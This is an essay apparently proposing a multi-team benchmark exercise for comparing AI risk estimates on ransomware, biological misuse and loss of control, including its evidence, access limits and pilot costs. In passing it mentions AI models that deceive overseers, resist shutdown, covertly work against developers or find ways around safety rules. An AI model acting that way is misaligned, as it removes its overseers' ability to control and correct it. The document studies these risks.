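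Teams could also interpret the same trial differently. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. One team might enter 1 (no effect) in its model and another 1.4, both citing the same paper. Other evidence would make their estimates differ more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested novices on screen, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A team that checked its uplift figure only against on-screen tests could conclude that the figure was right when the laboratory evidence supported a different one.

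The organisers of an AI exercise could arrange with researchers running such a trial to collect sealed predictions before the results are published. Each team would give percentiles for the success rate in each group and for the ratio between them, and would state how its total risk would change under several possible results. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters a similar question about a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. After the trial, the organisers could score the predictions and check whether the teams changed their totals as they had said they would.

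One trial can supply several questions. Parry and colleagues scored forecasters on 12 questions with known outcomes, though forecasts about the same trial tend to be right or wrong together. The organisers would also need to keep the outcome definitions fixed. After their trial had ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success in one task. They had good practical reasons, but anyone who had forecast the original outcome would have been predicting a different event.

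A future exercise could test the forecasters' predictions. They expect 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeats the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

### What else could teams check?

A cyber range is a replica computer network on which people can safely practise attacks. For the ransomware model, organisers could build a range resembling a medium-sized manufacturer and count how often attackers with Model X get through each step. The number of runs needed depends on how big an effect they want to detect. In SaferAI's model, the chance of initial access rises from 60% to 66% with the AI of October 2025. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, organisers would need roughly 1,000 runs with the AI model and 1,000 without it. They would need about 110 of each to detect the rise to 77% that SaferAI's model gives for a hypothetical stronger AI. The results would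 still be a poor guide to attacks on real firms if the range had simpler defences or nobody was watching the network.

Incident counts test the model as a whole. SaferAI's baseline implies 128 successful attacks a year. Random variation would usually move the count by no more than about 20%, so an accurate count could easily distinguish between teams whose estimates differed by a factor of two. But many victims never report an attack. If the reporting rate could be anywhere from 20% to 50%, the true number is uncertain by a factor of 2.5. A model can also get the total right because its errors in the number of attempts and the success rate cancel out.

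Nobody will observe 2027 without Model X, so the count can test only each team's estimate of the total with the model. Testing the uplift, which is the difference between the totals with and without it, requires experiments or comparisons with firms or periods less affected by criminals' use of AI.

Forecasts about AI abilities can be checked sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of biology experts and superforecasters, the median respondent expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a paper on the survey, reports that AI models had already done so. These respondents underestimated how fast test scores would rise, while the forecasters in the laboratory trial overestimated how much AI would help people do lab work. If a risk model multiplied estimates of both,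 the errors could partly cancel and the total could look reasonable.

The survey can also be checked without waiting for an outbreak. Its median expert had expected this advance to make a human-caused epidemic five times as likely, but the median in Parry and colleagues' later survey was no higher than the original baseline. The two surveys used different panels and definitions of an outbreak, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But it is a reason to ask the same people again once a condition is met, instead of assuming that their conditional forecasts will match what they then believe.

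### Which parameters stay uncheckable?

The number of people who would try to cause a catastrophe is probably the hardest parameter to check in a misuse model. Suppose that after a trial, every team agrees that 5% of attempts would succeed, but one team expects an attempt every ten years and another expects ten a year. Their estimates of successful attempts per year would still differ by a factor of 100.

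Waiting for outcomes would not soon show whether the estimate is right. Even if the highest estimate in the six-team example were correct, there would be a 74% chance of a century without a catastrophe.

The size of the worst losses also can't be measured, because ordinary ransomware records contain few extreme cases and are a poor guide to an attack unlike any before it. For loss of control, researchers can run experiments to test whether an AI model deceives its overseers or resists being shut down, but they can't measure how often a more capable successor would do so in the real world, or whether people would recover in time. Teams that passed every available test could therefore still be wrong about the parameters that determine the result, and their agreement on those parameters would mostly show that they reason alike.

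Omitted scenarios are even harder to catch. In the ASSURANCE exercise, comparing the teams' lists revealed accidents that individual teams had missed, but it could not reveal an accident that every team had missed. If nobody has imagined an attack, no team will count it in its total, and no organiser would think to write a calibration question about it.

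## Is such an exercise feasible for AI?

A four-team exercise on ransomware looks feasible in under a year for roughly a million dollars. An exercise on biological attacks would also need secure premises and evidence that developers now share with very few outsiders. One on loss of control would first need a threat model precise enough for several teams to analyse.

### A reactor has boundaries and failure records

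Analysts can list a reactor's pumps, valves and circuits and look up how often most of them fail, but AI misuse has no comparable set of parts. Touzet and colleagues explain why regulators could not simply give AI developers a fixed list of accidents to guard against, as they do for reactors. People use the same AI model in countless settings, and new abilities appear without warning. Some AI models find ways around safety rules, and nobody can test a loss of control directly.

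DIGMAP's participants dealt with a milder version of this problem by setting the boundary of the analysis themselves. According to Porthin and colleagues, they left out the plant's power supply, false alarms and anything staff might do by hand. In an AI exercise, the brief would set the boundary, and the results would hold only inside it. For example, if one compromised supplier let criminals into hundreds of firms at once, a brief that treated each firm separately would leave out most of the damage.

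Sparse failure records are a problem in nuclear risk analysis as well as in AI. Nuclear analysts have long records for pumps but few for digital protection systems, which change with every software update. DIGMAP's participants used made-up failure data, and Porthin and colleagues say that risk estimates for such systems are bound to be very uncertain. The exercise still showed where the teams disagreed, because organisers can compare how teams use the same data even if the data aren't real.

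DIGMAP's teams at least knew how the system was wired, while teams modelling a biological attack would have to guess some of the structure as well as the numbers. Test results are also weaker evidence for AI. A valve that opens reliably on a test bench will probably open in the plant, but Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that AI test results mean much outside the test setting.

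The biggest difference is that attackers adapt. A criminal gang may change its methods when its victims improve their defences, whereas a pump doesn't change its behaviour when the operator installs a second one. Touzet and colleagues say that such adaptation quickly makes models built on past cyberattacks obsolete.

Organisers could handle this by asking each team for two totals, one in which attackers and defenders behave as they did last year and one in which they respond to each other. Suppose four teams estimate the first total at $80 million, $100 million, $120 million and $160 million, and the second at $40 million, $100 million, $300 million and $800 million. The highest estimate is twice the lowest for the first total and 20 times the lowest for the second. The organisers would then know that the teams disagree mostly about how people will react, and could look for evidence on that,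 such as what gangs did after earlier police operations.

This works for ransomware because last year's behaviour is partly recorded. For a pandemic or a loss of control, even the first total would rest mostly on judgement. An exercise could still measure how much the teams' judgements differ, but it would have little data for reducing those differences.

### Can an exercise keep up with AI?

DIGMAP took four years, and it built on a shared vocabulary of digital failures that an earlier working group had finished in 2014. AI is changing much faster. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that the length of tasks AI models complete 80% of the time in METR's tests was doubling every 4.2 months. Length here means the time a skilled person needs for the task. If that pace continued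 for four years, the length would grow almost 3,000-fold.

METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. If an exercise used a score on those tasks to describe its AI model, that measure could become unusable before the exercise finished.

The simplest way to deal with AI models changing during the exercise is to use one fixed version, as the ransomware protocol does. The teams never run the model themselves, so it wouldn't matter if the developer withdrew it halfway through. By the time the organisers published, the estimate for that model would be mainly of historical interest. The findings about the teams should stay useful for longer, because a better AI model won't resolve a disagreement between two teams that count attempts differently.

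But teams could disagree in new ways about a stronger model, as SaferAI's experts did when they imagined more capable AI. The alternative is to have each team estimate risk at several levels of ability, much as those experts did, so that the organisers get a curve from each team. In this invented example, two teams estimate yearly harm.

| | Weaker AI model | Middle | Stronger AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
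| First team | $100 million | $130 million | $170 million |
| Second team | $60 million | $150 million | $400 million |
| Ratio of higher to lower | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

If an exercise used only the middle model, the teams would nearly agree. But the curves show that they disagree about both the starting point and how fast the danger grows.

Curves take more work. The ransomware protocol has 12 parameters, so three levels of AI plus the comparison case would mean 48 estimates per team instead of 24. The levels also need definitions that still distinguish between models as they improve. If the highest level means "solves every task in Cybench", two later models that both do so will be placed at the same level even if one is more capable. Organisers could define the levels by what an attacker can get done, for example moving from one stolen password to administrator rights on a company network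 without human help. Someone would then have to judge whether a new model meets the description, and people could disagree about that as well.

Freezing one model is probably better for a first exercise. The teams would have enough to learn without also drawing curves, which a second exercise could add.

### Who may see the evidence?

Some details would help an attacker and others would help a competitor, and these call for different precautions.

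The worry about helping attackers applies mainly to biological threat models, because a useful one shows which steps are hardest. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Canadian AI Safety Institute's view that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods, but withhold information such as test questions on biological weapons and ways of getting past safeguards.

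A closed exercise could divide its results in the same way. The teams would work in secure rooms, and the organisers would publish the methods, the spread of estimates after each phase and the teams' values for each step under a neutral label. Readers could learn that the teams differed by a factor of 30 on "step 4" without learning what step 4 was. Readers couldn't judge which team was right, so a few vetted reviewers who had not taken part would need to check the work. Vetting the teams would shrink an already small pool.

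Commercial secrets are harder to work around because the developers hold them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, partly because some of it concerns computing power or training. Instead, Anthropic gives outside evaluators access and lets them report their conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

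The first results show that this access is useful but limited. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That is a good reason to show it to more than one team, since readers can't tell from one team's report how differently another would have interpreted the same evidence.

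Redaction would damage a benchmark exercise more than a single assessment, because the intermediate results that explain why the teams' totals differ are the numbers a company is most likely to want removed, even though the totals themselves may be harmless to publish. One solution is to publish the ratios between the teams' estimates instead. For example, readers could learn that estimates of how many attackers get past a company's safeguards differ by a factor of 12 without learning much about how strong the safeguards are. The company and the organisers would have to agree on such a rule before the teams started.

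A closed exercise would most need publication rights on chemical and biological risks, where reviewers' rights are weakest. According to Reuters, SecureBio, the non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers of access and needs approval to publish. METR doesn't need approval and can publicly challenge redactions. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

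OpenAI's arrangements illustrate a different problem. In November 2026 it announced four outside assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with protocols for a secure on-site environment and for settling disputes. Each has its own subject, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

- Apollo Research examines whether AI models could covertly work against their developers.
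- Goodfire analyses models during training.
- METR assesses alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Critics have focused on the assessors' limited access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the partners credible but says they get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

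The division of labour is the bigger obstacle to a benchmark exercise, because four groups answering four different questions produce no spread of estimates to measure. Organisers would need at least two of these groups to answer the same question, such as what share of determined attackers would get past the safeguards, and to seal their answers before comparing them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, comes close to recommending this. It calls on companies to admit several organisations and encourage them to say where their conclusions differ, but it doesn't call for each organisation to be given the same question.

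The ransomware case can start without any of this access. Independent testers can produce most of the evidence by testing a released AI model, and the incident evidence doesn't come from developers. The safeguard question is the main one that needs a developer's records. Because safeguards are a separate factor in the protocol, organisers could leave that factor unresolved in a first exercise and report the uplift for attackers with unrestricted access.

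### Are there enough independent teams?

Organisers might look for participants among the signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter, who include people from METR, SecureBio, Transluce, SaferAI and several universities, signing in a personal capacity. But the letter is about evaluating AI systems and AI companies' practices, and testing an AI model is a different skill from estimating how often criminals will attack a factory.

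People with the second skill work in other industries. Touzet and colleagues describe a strong push from cyber insurers to express risk in money, and a widely used framework called FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) that produces an expected loss per year. Analysts who use FAIR already answer a question close to the one in the ransomware case. But applied versions of FAIR often assume that events are independent and that extreme losses are rare, so two FAIR teams could agree on a total that is too low.

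A team of three could combine a risk modeller, someone who knows how attackers work and someone who can interpret AI test results. Four teams would need 12 people, and the full ten-team design would need 30. Finding 12 seems achievable, but finding 30 may not be, particularly for biological attacks, where the organisers would also have to vet everyone.

Teams also need to be independent of AI developers. Reuters reports that experts worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. The Evaluator Forum letter would bar evaluators that a company owns or governs, that have other significant business with it, or whose payment depends on their findings. Those are sensible rules for recruiting teams, but teams that meet them could still share colleagues, training and favourite risk models.

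Could language models fill the empty places? An organiser could create 20 simulated teams in an afternoon, but if their errors are correlated they carry much less information than 20 separate teams. When every pair of teams has the same correlation *ρ* between their errors, *k* teams are worth this many independent ones:

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

With an assumed correlation of 0.5, 20 simulated teams are equivalent to 1.9 independent teams, and 100 are equivalent to 1.98. The limit is two, however many teams are added. The spread of their estimates would also understate their error, because it leaves out the error the teams share. If each team's errors had a standard deviation of 0.93 on the log scale, organisers would see a spread of only about 0.66. Estimates would typically differ from the middle by a factor of 4.5, while the typical error would be a factor of 8.5. The formula applies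 to human teams too, but their correlation is probably lower when they have different employers and backgrounds.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* compares two language models with human assessors on a simpler task, judging whether AI agents (systems that plan and use tools by themselves) had behaved safely. One model disagreed with the human annotators in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages the models were more lenient than people because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. A lenient model would tend to underestimate harm in a risk exercise, and every simulated team built on it would share that bias.

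An organiser could rehearse all five phases with simulated teams before paying anyone, to find out whether the reporting form works and whether numbers can be transferred between the spreadsheets. The simulated teams' estimates should not be included in the measured spread.

### Who has organised anything like this?

The nearest precedent is a series of joint tests by the government institutes that evaluate AI. In 2024 they formed a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Singapore.

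For the first test, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same AI model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public capability benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported these scores for school mathematics and for reading comprehension, which used different scales:

| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first attempt (%) | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
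| Mathematics, after shared debugging (%) | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The institutes shared their code and output logs, and traced the differences in mathematics scores to how the software extracted the answer from the model's text and how long the model could write. The gap between the highest and lowest scores then shrank from 6.5 points to 1.6. This was in effect a small staged exercise, and the institutes found the same kind of simple mistake as DIGMAP's participants did.

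The reading gap, by contrast, arose because the American institute had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two gave basic instructions. All three approaches were legitimate. The institutes discussed reporting a range of scores across different levels of effort, and the evidence pack for an AI exercise could include such a range.

*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) reports that the second joint exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, tested how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages. The third covered AI agents, with one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on cybersecurity. The first part used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, and UK AISI calls the exercise the network's largest test to date.

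The cybersecurity part shows how the network's aims differ from those of a benchmark exercise. Teams from the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office first ran two capability benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, with a common set-up. Each then varied different settings, such as the number of attempts or the length of text the agent could produce, and other members analysed the transcripts. Dividing the work let them cover more settings, but because they did not each carry out the whole analysis, they couldn't measure how much the result depended on who did it.

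The tests had a problem that would affect any AI evidence pack. The agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. More capable models could probably have worked around these faults, so the scores may have been too low. A risk team that used such scores without adjusting them would underestimate the model's capabilities.

Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) have since run a smaller joint evaluation of whether agents expose sensitive data during ordinary use. The institutes did not estimate the probability or cost of real-world harm in any of these exercises. But they have met weekly, recorded their choices, exchanged code and published disagreements, and they belong to governments, which makes them more plausible hosts for a closed exercise than a company or a small non-profit.

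Touzet and colleagues' survey of five industries suggests who might require such work and what they might do with it.

| Industry | Who sets the rules or standards | How risk models are used |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | National regulators, following standards such as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency | To estimate overall risk, alongside fixed accidents that the plant must survive |
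| Aviation | International Civil Aviation Organization | To rate hazards by likelihood and severity, alongside fixed design requirements |
| Cybersecurity | Industry frameworks, with pressure from insurers | To score the severity of flaws and, increasingly, to estimate losses |
| Finance | National supervisors, following the Basel Committee | To keep likely losses within limits, alongside stress tests |
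| US Navy submarines | The Navy's SUBSAFE programme | Only in selected cases, such as new battery systems |

Bank stress tests are the most useful model for an organiser. Supervisors require banks to test themselves against fixed scenarios, such as a severe recession. The EU AI Office could similarly give every developer one common misuse scenario to estimate in addition to its own scenarios. The Code of Practice doesn't require this, but the AI Office would get several estimates for the same scenario with little extra work. Developers have an interest in low estimates, so the comparison would work better if at least one independent team also estimated that scenario.

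The Navy's SUBSAFE program provides the strongest argument against the whole idea. The Navy doesn't certify submarines based on probabilistic estimates, because nobody can verify them, and accepts only evidence from observation, measurement or tests. A benchmark exercise would show a regulator how much AI risk estimates vary but wouldn't make them verifiable, and a large enough spread might persuade the regulator to take the Navy's view.

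For AI, Touzet and colleagues list who should audit the models and whether results should be public among the questions that governments have yet to answer. An exercise could reasonably publish the estimates under team numbers and name the participants separately. Teams could then give an unusual answer without worrying about losing their next contract. With only four teams, though, readers could probably guess which team produced which estimate.

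In DIGMAP, a regulator helped define the case and interpret the results. The AI Office or a national institute could do the same for AI, as long as it didn't also use the results to judge a particular company's model. Developers would have a strong reason to argue over the brief if their product's release depended on the results.

Funding should come from a source that doesn't gain from a low estimate, most obviously a government. A fund paid for by several developers would also work if the organisers chose the teams and no developer could withdraw its share after seeing the results.

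### What would a small pilot cost?

No published budget exists for an exercise like this, so the estimate relies on assumptions. The pilot is the four-team version of the ransomware protocol. Each team has three people who work half-time while a phase is open. Two organisers work full-time throughout.

| Stage | Calendar weeks | Person-weeks per team |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers write the brief, collect evidence and recruit | 12 | 0 |
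| Test of the brief, then free analysis | 8 | 12 |
| Common scenarios | 4 | 3 |
| Common structure | 4 | 3 |
| Common evidence | 4 | 4.5 |
| Common values | 2 | 1.5 |
| Meeting and revised estimates | 2 | 1.5 |
| Correcting errors, analysis and report | 8 | 1.5 |
| Total | 44 | 27 |

The teams work for only part of each later phase, because the organisers need time to merge lists and check submissions. Four teams need 27 person-weeks each, or 108 in all, and the organisers need 88. Eight experts who estimate the total risk directly, at two days each, add about 3. The total is 199 person-weeks, or about 46 person-months. At an assumed $20,000 per person-month for pay and overheads, the pilot would cost about $920,000 and take ten months.

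Recent evaluation projects suggest that an exercise of this size is manageable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months if they work full-time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. The exercise would take about twice as much effort as Apollo's pilot, spread over four teams and an organiser.

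The assumptions about the teams' working time and the ten-month schedule could easily be wrong. If the teams needed twice as long, the total would rise to about 71 person-months and $1.4 million. Ten months is short because it allows for only one version of the brief. DIGMAP's participants redefined their case several times after seeing early results, and an AI exercise might have to do the same.

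The ten-team design, including its two late-joining teams, would take about 75 person-months, or $1.5 million, even if the organisers' work didn't grow. It could test for anchoring and order effects. The four-team pilot can't test for these effects or reliably measure the spread of estimates, so it would mainly produce a tested brief, a list of the teams' errors and misread definitions, and a first indication of where they disagree.

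INESIA, the French institute in the network, recommends that evaluators with limited resources first settle what decision the work will inform and which results would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those show something. The exercise could likewise stop after the free phase. By then the organisers would have spent about 88 person-weeks, or roughly $400,000, and would know how far apart the teams' estimates were and which attacks each team had left out. If the totals fell within a factor of two and the scenario lists matched, there would be little disagreement left for the later phases to explain, and the rest of the money might be better spent on a harder threat model.
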